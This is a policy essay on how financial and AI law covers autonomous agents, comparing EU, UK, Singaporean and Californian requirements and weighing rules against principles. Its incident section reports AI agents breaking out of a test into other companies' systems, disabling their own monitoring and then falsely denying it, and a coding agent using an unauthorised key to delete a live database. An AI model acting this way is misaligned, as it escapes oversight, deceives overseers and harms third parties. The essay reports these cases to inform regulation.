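| Boundary | Old program that pays invoices by fixed rules | Payment agent built on a small language model | Drafting tool built on a very large model |
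|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| The AI Agent Index's definition | Outside | Probably inside | Outside |
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | Outside | Outside | Inside, but the duties fall on the developer |
| Providing payment services to others | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Permission to move money | Inside | Inside | Outside |

Only the boundary based on permissions covers both systems that can empty the company's account and leaves out the one that can't. The activity test misses those two systems because a company that pays its own bills isn't selling a payment service. That exclusion makes sense in a law that protects a payment firm's customers, but not in one meant to protect suppliers or the company itself from a faulty agent.

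A permission test can also underestimate what agents can do when a company divides a task between them. One agent might change suppliers' bank details while another sends the payments, with neither seeming very powerful alone. The test should therefore count what connected agents can do together. Permissions are also only as reliable as the security that enforces them. Anand and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had given them permission to enter it. For a developer's most capable systems, lawmakers also need a test of what the agent could do if its restrictions failed.

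Such a test is harder to administer because an agent's abilities depend on its tools and instructions as well as its model. A company can list its agent's permissions in an afternoon, but it may need weeks of testing to find out what the agent can do without them, and the next update may change the result. A developer that runs the test itself also has the same incentive as the German banks that estimated their own risks.

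### Treating the same function alike

Paech argues for a broader solution, which he calls functional equivalence. Regulators would treat two activities alike if they do the same thing and create the same risks, whatever their names or technology. This would be faster, because a regulator could extend an existing requirement to a new product by administrative decision, without waiting for the legislature. Under such a test, the FCA might have asked in 2021 whether a three-month instalment loan put borrowers at the same risk as other short-term credit, without waiting for the exemption to change.

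Firms may not know whether they are covered, because two products are rarely identical and someone has to decide which similarities matter. Interest-free credit, like a credit card, can lead customers to borrow too much, but the debt doesn't grow with interest. An agent that compares loans resembles both a broker and a search engine, and lawyers could argue for either classification in good faith.

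In 1946 the US Supreme Court defined an "investment contract" in securities law by its function, as an arrangement in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The case concerned plots in a Florida orange grove, but the SEC could apply the same test some 70 years later to digital tokens, which no list of investments written in 1946 could have included.

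The drawback was a long dispute over what the test covered. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple over its sales of a token called XRP. In 2023 a judge decided that the company's direct sales to institutions met the test but that its anonymous sales of the same token on exchanges did not. The case did not end until August 2025. Meanwhile, other companies had to decide whether to register, leave the country, or carry on and risk a lawsuit.

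Uncertainty about scope can also harm a firm more than uncertainty about a duty. A regulated bank that misreads a principle may have to pay compensation, but it usually has a supervisor to ask. In Britain, a firm that carries on a regulated activity without permission commits a crime and may be unable to enforce its contracts. A cautious firm may therefore abandon a useful product that might be regulated and lose the business to a less cautious firm.

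This objection justifies limiting regulators' use of functional equivalence, but not abandoning it. A regulator could publish examples of what is and isn't covered, and answer firms' questions before they launch a product. If it decides that an existing product is covered, it could give firms a few months to apply for permission and penalize only what they do after the deadline. Firms that hid what their product did would not deserve the same protection. The legislature should still decide which main functions are covered, because otherwise a regulator could keep extending its own powers by finding new similarities to what it already regulates.

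### Technology companies at the boundary of British finance

Personal AI agents may perform the same function as a regulated firm. Suppose someone tells a general-purpose assistant to find a cheap £5,000 loan and apply for it. A human broker who did this for a living would normally need the FCA's permission. The assistant's developer may be a technology company that has never considered itself a financial firm, and it may not have designed the assistant to arrange loans.

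British law already determines which companies need permission largely by what they do, so a company that calls itself a technology business can still be covered. Arranging credit, starting payments from a customer's bank account and arranging investments can all require permission if a company does them as a business. The FCA's November 2026 guidance also focuses on what an agent does, so an agent that only explains how interest works raises fewer regulatory questions.

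In difficult cases, coverage depends on who is carrying on the activity. If the developer receives a commission from the lender, it looks much like a broker. If the customer pays a flat monthly fee for an assistant that can fill in any online form, the developer could argue that the customer is applying for the loan with the help of software. The customer faces the same risk in both cases, that the assistant may choose an unsuitable loan. A rule that covered only developers who receive commission would also be easy to avoid, because a developer could charge lenders for advertising instead.

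In January 2026 the FCA asked one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, to review how AI could change retail financial services in the longer term and how regulation might need to respond. Financial regulation could cover a developer once it lets its assistant complete a loan application, payment or investment for a customer, however the developer earns its income. Regulating every general-purpose assistant would instead impose heavy costs on products that rarely handle financial transactions. A developer could stay outside the narrower boundary by requiring customers to take the last step themselves, but only if those customers see the terms and can realistically choose another offer.

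## What current requirements ask of those who build and run agents

A company that knows a law covers its agents must still work out what the law requires. By late 2026 it could consult a European regulation whose oversight duties had not yet started, British statements about older laws, a voluntary framework from Singapore, a Californian reporting law and developers' own promises. These texts are fairly clear about who is responsible for an agent but much less clear about what the company must be able to prove.

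### The European duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour and reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it in a "safe state", which could be difficult when an agent is halfway through a batch of payments.

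The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). An inspector can check whether they have that authority by reading the company's procedures. An employee who needs a manager's permission to stop the system does not have it. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them.

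Both articles consist mainly of principles. The main exception is a detailed rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, unless the law treats this requirement as disproportionate for policing or border control.

None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. From then on, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers isn't high-risk, so it will remain outside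 these duties.

### British statements about laws already in force

The DRCF regulators' joint statement of 30 October 2026 concerns personal AI agents, which act for an individual. Like the forum's earlier paper, it states that autonomy does not reduce a deployer's responsibility. It creates no duties of its own and relies on the consumer, financial, data protection and communications laws that the four regulators enforce.

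One of the four, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that a business dealing with the public is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding, but businesses that break the consumer law behind it can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reported that in October the data protection regulator, the ICO, took the same position on personal data.

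The comparison with an employee settles who pays for a mistake, but not how closely a company should supervise an agent.

On 16 November the same regulators wrote to ministers about their joint work and what they expect of firms launching personal agents (DRCF, 2026). In a passage quoted by Loosemore (2026) in *Latest Agentic Score*, they ask firms to approach regulators "early and openly" and complain that not all have done so. A technology company outside financial regulation can probably ignore that request without breaking any law, but an FCA-regulated firm has less choice because one of the FCA's Principles already requires openness with regulators.

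A week later the FCA published its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu reports that regulated firms must be able to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for this even if they buy the system from a supplier. The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank would have to decide how to recognise such an agent, how to check what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

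Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that a firm should establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have handed over. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA followed up at the end of November with examples of good and poor practice, which emphasised clear limits on what agents may do. All of this is guidance on rules that already bind firms, chiefly the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers. It is still more demanding than the joint statement, because a firm with good controls but no records could fall short of it.

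### Singapore, California and a developer's promise

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and carries no penalties, although a court might one day treat it as evidence of what careful companies do. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, make humans "meaningfully accountable", test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It also recommends human approval at selected points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. Article 14 has no equivalent to these audits.

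California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

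The deadlines are precise, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

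Developers have also set standards for themselves. OpenAI stated in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This claim is more exact than the stop button provision in Article 14, which sets no time limit, and anyone with access to the system could test it.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody orders a halt. An agent that makes 2,000 payments in a four-hour afternoon, or about one every seven seconds, would make roughly five more after the order. If staff took 20 minutes to notice the problem, the agent would already have made about 167 payments in that time. Stopping a model's output also does not end a program that the agent has started on another company's computer. The commitment is voluntary and OpenAI can change it, unless OpenAI includes it in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

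| Duty | Test of compliance | Evidence owed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: providers make effective oversight possible | Whether overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Technical documentation, including the oversight measures | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, once the duty applies |
| AI Act, Article 26: deployers assign suitable overseers | Whether they have the competence, training, authority and support they need | Logs, kept for at least six months | The same |
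| British joint statement: deployers obey existing law whatever the agent's autonomy | The test in each existing law | Varies by law | Varies by law; up to 10% of turnover under consumer law |
| FCA expectations: firms understand and control their agents | The supervisor's judgement of the controls | A demonstration of autonomy, risks and controls | Action under existing FCA rules |
| Singapore's framework: companies limit risks and keep people accountable | No legal test | Nothing legally required | None under the framework |
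| SB 53: developers report critical safety incidents | Whether the report arrived within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI's commitment: model output stops after a halt order | 35 seconds | None owed to outsiders | None stated |

The only numerical tests are for how fast a developer reports an incident or stops a model. No text in the table sets a figure for how often an agent may make a mistake or how many of its mistakes a reviewer should catch.

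### Whether people can approve everything an agent does

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference that relying on a person in the loop for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic". She added that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that finance might need more sophisticated ways of holding people to account (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

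Breeden's statement doesn't conflict with Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt a system, through measures that suit its risks and autonomy. Apart from its rule on remote identification, the article doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The FCA's consumer guidance, as Business Quarter describes it, also accepts either approval of individual transactions or limits within which the agent acts alone. Breeden's objection applies mainly to companies and lawmakers that take "human oversight" to mean that a person must approve every action.

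A calculation supports her. If a person spends one minute on each of 2,000 payments a day, the reviews take more than 33 hours, about a full day's work for four people. At five seconds each, they take under three hours, but that is hardly enough time to open an invoice. A company that keeps only one reviewer has therefore chosen the shorter review, even if its policy says otherwise.

The length of agents' tasks adds to the difficulty. Breeden cited estimates by METR, a group that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks that models could complete had gone from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..." (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models' time horizons now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A model's time horizon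 is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Someone who must approve the result of a 27-hour task may have only an afternoon to judge more than three days of skilled work.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent can choose whether to approve its actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval with watching, which is closer to what Article 14 describes. A month later, in an article on the agent's automatic mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the requests they saw. Most of those requests may have deserved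 approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Testing whether reviewers catch errors requires an experiment in which the researchers know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports one in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
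|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They were reading scans, not checking an agent's actions, so the percentages don't apply to reviewing invoices or software. But the radiologists had the competence and training that Article 26 requires, and this did little to protect them from wrong suggestions. A deployer could test its own reviewers by adding known errors to their work and counting how many they catch, which would give better evidence of their performance than a certificate of training.

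Weak approval also affects who takes the blame. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that a company which names a human "owner" for each agent may be shifting responsibility to an employee who can't fully inspect the agent and has little power to stop it. The article draws on a study that interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, who ended up explaining and defending decisions that AI systems had made. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but it illustrates why "authority" in Article 26 deserves as much attention from inspectors as "training".

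### What the duties would have meant in 2026

The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 allow a rough test of these texts. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into another company's systems. Even without the postponement, it is unclear whether Articles 14 and 26 would have applied. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, 2026). OpenAI's evaluation was supposed to stay isolated but didn't, so it fits neither category well.

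SB 53 applies to developers, but a break-in that injures nobody is reportable only if it meets another part of the definition. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a higher catastrophic risk. Good evidence existed in this case. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and in August it published estimates of how many had taken part and what seemed to have motivated them. But nothing in the table gives an outside investigator a right to records of agents' behaviour and reasoning.

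Information Age (November 2026), in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal in June and that the Australian government was not told until September. SB 53 sets a 15-day limit for reporting, but the reports go to a Californian office, not to the victim. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify others. That organisation may not know about the breach, even though the developer whose agent got in may have a full log of it.

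In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", October 2026). The closest match in SB 53 is its provision on deception, which would also require the behaviour to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false denial shows why an agent's own account can't serve as the record that a company owes its supervisor. That record has to come from a system that the agent can't change.

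*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at a deployer, a small software company. Its coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found another access key in an unrelated file, and used that key to delete the storage that held the company's live database. The company would have answered to its customers under its contracts, and under data protection law if it had lost personal data. A rule that a person must approve deletions would have helped only if the company had enforced it at the storage system, because the agent was using a key that nobody had meant to give it. The storage provider's log could prove that the key was used, but proving who or what used it would also require the agent's own records.

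*AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute about their testing of agents. The ICO had found nobody in breach by early October.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). In Kaplow's terms, the state is asking a court to apply a standard to those safeguards. In the payment protection insurance dispute, the banks complained that a regulator was judging old conduct by new standards, and OpenAI could make a similar complaint. It would carry less weight if OpenAI already had reason to expect that its agents might leave a test environment.

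The outcome may therefore depend on what the company knew before July from earlier tests, incidents or staff who raised concerns. A lawsuit is a good way to find this out, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. But a lawsuit is slow and begins only after the harm, and this one had produced no ruling by early December.

### Relying on existing law

British regulators have chosen to rely on existing laws. The FCA states on its AI page that it doesn't plan extra rules, because firms need flexibility to adapt as technology changes and existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks. It also believes this approach best supports growth. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of America's Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa.

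The European delay gives this position some practical support, because general consumer and data protection law applied to agents throughout 2026 while the AI Act's special duties for high-risk systems were postponed. Businesses mostly agree with the regulators. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations consulted by the DRCF wanted to avoid legislation specific to agents but also wanted more clarity on how current rules apply. Companies that would have to pay for new duties have a reason to prefer existing ones, but their request for clarity is harder to dismiss.

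The regulators have described gaps. In April, a post from their forum acknowledged that the challenges of agentic AI were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Neely reports that in October the ICO conceded that current methods of training AI models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and raised the matter with the government. It also asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents.

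It can be hard to tell which duties apply to whom, partly because several companies may contribute to one agent. SCL's *When AI Acts* gives the example of a deployment in which different organisations supply the model, the software that coordinates it, the tools and the data. Data protection law places heavier duties on the organisation that decides how to use personal data than on those that process it on its behalf. Each supplier can plausibly argue that it only processes data on another's behalf.

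Current requirements are also weak on developers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability, especially for those who build the models. British guidance concentrates on whoever deploys an agent, which works when a bank or shop offers the agent to its customers, but less well when a change to the model causes the same fault at hundreds of deployers, none of which could have found it by testing alone. In the July break-in, the developer was running the agents itself, and the victim had never agreed to deal with them.

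Existing law is therefore fairly good at holding deployers responsible for harm to their own customers. It does much less to ensure that anyone keeps the records needed to establish what an agent did, or to protect people who have no relationship with the company running it. In Britain, Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA made seven recommendations, and the FCA will examine the limits of what it regulates within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The FCA will not change the Consumer Duty or the rules for senior managers, though A&O Shearman expects it to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The Treasury also plans to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to agents that pay on someone's behalf.

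## When to fix the detail in advance, and how to replace it when it ages

The FCA has decided against extra rules for AI, partly because firms need room to adapt as the technology changes. That is a good reason only if the rules would go out of date before they had been useful enough to justify the work of writing them, which depends on how often people would use them and how long they would last.

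### What a rule costs and how long it must last

Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write than principles but less to apply. Lawmakers pay for the writing once, but companies, supervisors and courts pay to apply a principle every time they use it, so frequent use strengthens the case for a rule. He adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

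His comparison can be extended to show how long a rule must last. The extension is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose a rule on payment agents costs £2 million more to write than a principle, and saves £500 in advice and argument each time a company or supervisor uses it:

Break-even time = extra writing cost ÷ (uses per month × saving per use)

If the rule is used 1,000 times a month, it saves £500,000 a month and pays for itself in 4 months. If it is used 100 times a month, it takes 40 months.

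This assumes that the rule still suits the agents it covers. Suppose instead that it gives the wrong answer in 2% of uses in the first month, 4% in the second and so on. Each wrong answer costs £1,500, perhaps because staff waste time on needless approvals or because a bad payment goes through.

Net saving in month t = uses × (£500 − 2% × t × £1,500) = uses × (£500 − £30t)

| | 1,000 uses a month | 100 uses a month |
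|---|---|---|
| Break-even if the rule keeps fitting | 4 months | 40 months |
| Break-even if the rule ages | 5 months | Never |
| Last month in which the rule saves money | 16th | 16th |
| Result by then, after the cost of writing | £1.92 million gain | £1.61 million loss |

Ageing hardly changes when the frequently used rule breaks even, but the rarely used rule never breaks even. The frequently used rule needs replacing earlier than its users might expect. In the 17th month it still gives the right answer about two times in three, but it already costs more than it saves. If nobody replaces it, its earlier gains are all gone by the 28th month.

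Real rules may age faster than this, because companies look for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer in their favour, as they did with the 90% lease test. Companies may also ask for more detail than the regulator can afford to maintain, because they get much of the saving while the regulator bears most of the cost of writing the rules.

Some parts of a requirement go out of date faster than others. A duty to record the time, amount and recipient of each payment will be useful however the agent works. A list of test questions that an agent must answer correctly may be useless within months, once developers have trained their models on similar questions. A lawmaker can therefore fix the recording duty in a rule and put the test questions somewhere easier to change.

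Length alone is a poor reason to avoid a rule. Kaplow gives the example of complex rules on routes for hazardous loads. Most drivers never carry such loads and can ignore the rules, while the few who carry them regularly have good reason to learn them. Similarly, a company whose agents only write drafts could ignore detailed rules for agents that can move money.

### What a regulator can learn by waiting

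Kaplow's comparison assumes a regulator can learn the cost of complying by paying for research. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models the case where only the firms know their own costs. In the model, the regulator must require a safeguard from every firm or from none. It sets a rule before firms act, using its best guess. With a principle, firms act first, the regulator uses what they did to decide what the principle requires, and firms that guessed wrong then pay to change.

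One of their examples, multiplied by £1 million to make it easier to follow, has a safeguard that is worth £500,000 to the public for each firm that installs it. It costs some firms £100,000 and others £1 million, and changing course later costs £50,000. The regulator expects half the firms to have low costs, but the true share could be anything from none to all. On that guess, a rule requiring the safeguard would lose money:

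£500,000 − (50% × £100,000) − (50% × £1,000,000) = −£50,000 per firm

The best rule is therefore to require nothing, which produces no gain. With a principle, low-cost firms install the safeguard because they think the regulator may well demand it, and high-cost firms wait. If 70% of firms install it, the regulator learns that it is usually cheap and requires it from everyone. The average gain is then £115,000 per firm, even after the late installers pay extra. If only 30% install it, the regulator requires nothing, and the early installers remove it at an average cost of £15,000 across all firms.

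Averaged over all possible shares, the principle gains £76,000 per firm. The gain falls to £46,000 if the share is more likely to be close to half, because the regulator then has less to learn. Uncertainty about costs is therefore a reason to start with a principle, apart from the cost of writing rules.

This works only if firms can change course cheaply. If there are many firms and changing costs more, they all make the same choice at the start, so the regulator learns nothing and the best rule does at least as well as a principle. A rule made in advance also prevents a dominant firm from manipulating the regulator's decision. Under a principle, if late changes are expensive, such a firm can leave the safeguard out and count on the regulator not to demand it later.

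Thousands of companies may deploy payment agents, and most can change an approval threshold in an afternoon, so a regulator could learn a lot by watching them. Only a few developers build the most capable AI models, and changing one after training can be expensive. Under the theoretical model, regulators therefore have more reason to settle a developer's basic safeguards before training begins. Kotowski and colleagues also suggest a mixture, in which a rule first forbids the lowest level of care and a principle later determines how much more firms must do.

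The model assumes perfect enforcement and a regulator that knows how much the safeguard is worth to the public. Neither assumption is realistic for agents. The model also leaves out the possibility that a firm installs something that only looks like the safeguard. Its results are more useful for deciding what a regulator should ask about than for setting thresholds.

### How fast agents change and how slowly rules do

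Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. If that trend held through two years of rulemaking, the length of task that models complete half the time would grow about a hundredfold:

2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100

At the older rate of one doubling every six to seven months, the increase would be 11 to 16 times. The table shows how long some requirements took and how many doublings would fit into the same period at the current rate.

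| Requirement | Start | End | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework for examining agents | Bank guidance leaves agents out, April 2026 | Framework issued, November 2026 | 7 | 2 |
| Market Access Rule | SEC proposal, January 2010 | First compliance date, July 2011 | 18 | 5 |
| FSA measures on PPI complaints | Ombudsman's letter, July 2008 | Measures published, August 2010 | 25 | 7 |
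| Buy-now-pay-later regulation | Woolard Review, February 2021 | New regime begins, July 2026 | 65 | 18 |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Commission proposal, April 2021 | First duties due after the postponement, December 2027 | 80 | 22 |

Eighteen doublings would multiply time horizons by about 260,000, though it isn't safe to assume the trend will last that long. But even the Market Access Rule, which the SEC completed quickly, took long enough for a 32-fold increase at the same rate, and the lease tests lasted more than forty years.

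Legal form explains much of the difference between these periods. The OCC's framework does not bind banks, so the OCC only had to change the instructions to its own examiners. Buy-now-pay-later regulation needed Parliament's approval. Speed can lead to mistakes. FASB replaced the 3% test for special purpose entities about 14 months after Enron corrected its accounts, and had to revise the new rule before the end of the same year.

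Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that legislation "will never keep up" and that traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas, though others would still need detailed rules. He pointed out that the FCA had acted on buy-now-pay-later loans before the new law, though its powers over them were limited until then.

Time horizon is an imperfect guide to how quickly oversight must change. In METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, explains several ways people misread it. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so time horizon isn't the time an AI can work alone. It is also based mostly on software tasks and varies greatly by type of work. For tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A company that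 uses AI to pay suppliers this way might see far less capability than the headline figure suggests.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for paying suppliers. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. A model's time horizon could double while its rate of mistaken payments stayed the same.

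The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

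AI also performs worse at work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the lengths OpenAI reported and 41 times those Google reported. METR's own update included tasks that require judgement, and METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI also warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

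These objections weaken the hundredfold figure as a forecast of what a payment agent will do in two years, but they do not weaken the case for expecting large changes. Even tenfold growth would make a rule that a person must check each finished task unworkable, because someone can review an hour's work in a few minutes, but not ten hours' work. The rule on recording each payment would still work at either rate of growth.

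### Changing the detail without changing the law

A legislature can keep a duty stable while the detail changes by using delegated technical standards. The law states the aim and authorises a regulator or expert body to write and revise binding specifications. The EU did this for automated trading with RTS 6.

British card payments show how such a standard can change. Technical standards limit how much a customer can spend by tapping a card without a further check, usually a PIN. This limit works much like the payment agent's £10,000 approval threshold. The standard also requires a check after several payments or a certain total, so a thief can't spend indefinitely in small amounts. In January 2021 the FCA consulted on raising the limit from £45 to £100, and shops could accept the larger payments that October. The FCA could make the change in nine months because it needed no new Act of Parliament.

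Delegation doesn't always save time. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because Europe's standards bodies were late with the specifications meant to detail those duties. Delegation can also hide political choices. A committee that decides how many wrong payments an agent may make is deciding how much loss other people must accept, and most of the experts available to serve on it may work for companies that sell or use agents. Publishing the committee's reasons and paying consumer representatives to attend would slow the process but make it harder for those companies to capture.

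Regulators can also endorse guidance that an industry writes for itself. In Britain, a group of financial trade bodies writes guidance on preventing money laundering and submits it to the Treasury for approval. A court deciding whether a firm broke the rules must consider whether the firm followed the approved guidance. Trade bodies know which controls work in practice, but they have an interest in describing their members' current habits as good enough, and approval then protects those habits. A regulator can limit this risk by testing the recommended controls before approving them and by making the approval expire after a fixed period.

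Publishing examples of good and poor practice is usually quicker. Supervisors compare how several firms handle the same problem and describe what worked and what didn't, usually without naming the firms. The FCA published such examples on agents in November, as Rathi had promised in June. The method uses evidence from real firms, as in the model by Kotowski and colleagues, and needs no change to the law.

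The speed comes partly from leaving out the safeguards of rulemaking. An example published without formal consultation may become a requirement in practice, because few firms will risk doing something different. The banks made a similar complaint about the FSA's list of failings in PPI sales. Firms may also copy an example that doesn't suit them. If the FCA praised a bank for having two people approve large payments, another bank might add a second person who approves them without checking. Such empty copying is easier to criticise if the regulator has explained why the practice worked.

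### Giving the detail an end date

A regulator can set a safe harbour to expire on a fixed date, so that it must decide by then whether the protected practice still works, and firms know in advance that their protection may end. American mortgage regulation shows the value of a deadline and how hard it is to enforce one. From 2014, lenders had legal protection for certain loans if the borrower's debt payments took no more than 43% of income. A temporary alternative protected loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages, were willing to buy. It was due to end by January 2021.

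Lenders came to depend on the alternative. The consumer finance regulator estimated that nearly a million loans made in 2018 relied on it because the borrowers' debts exceeded the 43% limit. The regulator extended the alternative in 2020, but the deadline also led it to reconsider the limit and replace it with a test based on the loan's price. A temporary safe harbour for payment agents could create the same dependence, especially if companies built their systems around it. Its regulator would need to start the review well before the deadline and collect evidence from companies that used other methods.

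A law can name an event, instead of a date, that starts a review. Without either trigger, a fixed number's effect can change even though the number stays the same. In the early 1970s the United States began requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Half a century later the threshold was still $10,000 but prices had risen about sevenfold, so the rule covered many transactions that its writers would have considered too small to report. Tying the threshold to inflation would have prevented this without a review.

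A trigger based on AI capability has to allow for uncertain measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits Cotra's January prediction that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra already considered the prediction much too conservative. If a law had required a review once any model passed 24 hours, lawyers could have argued in good faith about whether this model had. A review after every two doublings of the overall trend would be easier to defend, because the trend is more stable than a single estimate.

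Triggers closer to the harm may work even better, such as a rise in mistaken payments or a test in which reviewers miss too many planted errors. But a company that counts its own mistakes can delay the review by undercounting them. A regulator can also hold a review and change nothing. Publishing the result, with reasons for keeping each number, at least shows whether the regulator examined the numbers.

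A sunset clause ends the requirement itself unless lawmakers renew it. This can let a regulator act before it has complete evidence. The FCA can restrict a financial product for up to 12 months without consulting first. It used this power to ban the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds, which are high-risk company debt, to ordinary investors from January 2020. After consulting, it made the ban permanent a year later. In 2018, ESMA banned the sale of binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on prices, to ordinary investors. It had to reconsider the ban every three months, and renewed it until national regulators had adopted their own measures.

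In both cases, the regulators used the temporary period to prepare something lasting. Sunset clauses work less well when a legislature has to renew the rule, because inaction ends the protection. Voters may demand strict rules for agents after an accident, but three years later the companies that want those rules to lapse may be the only ones still paying attention. Automatic expiry is therefore safer for a detailed method than for the duty it serves. The company would still have to keep control of its payments if the rule describing how to do so expired.

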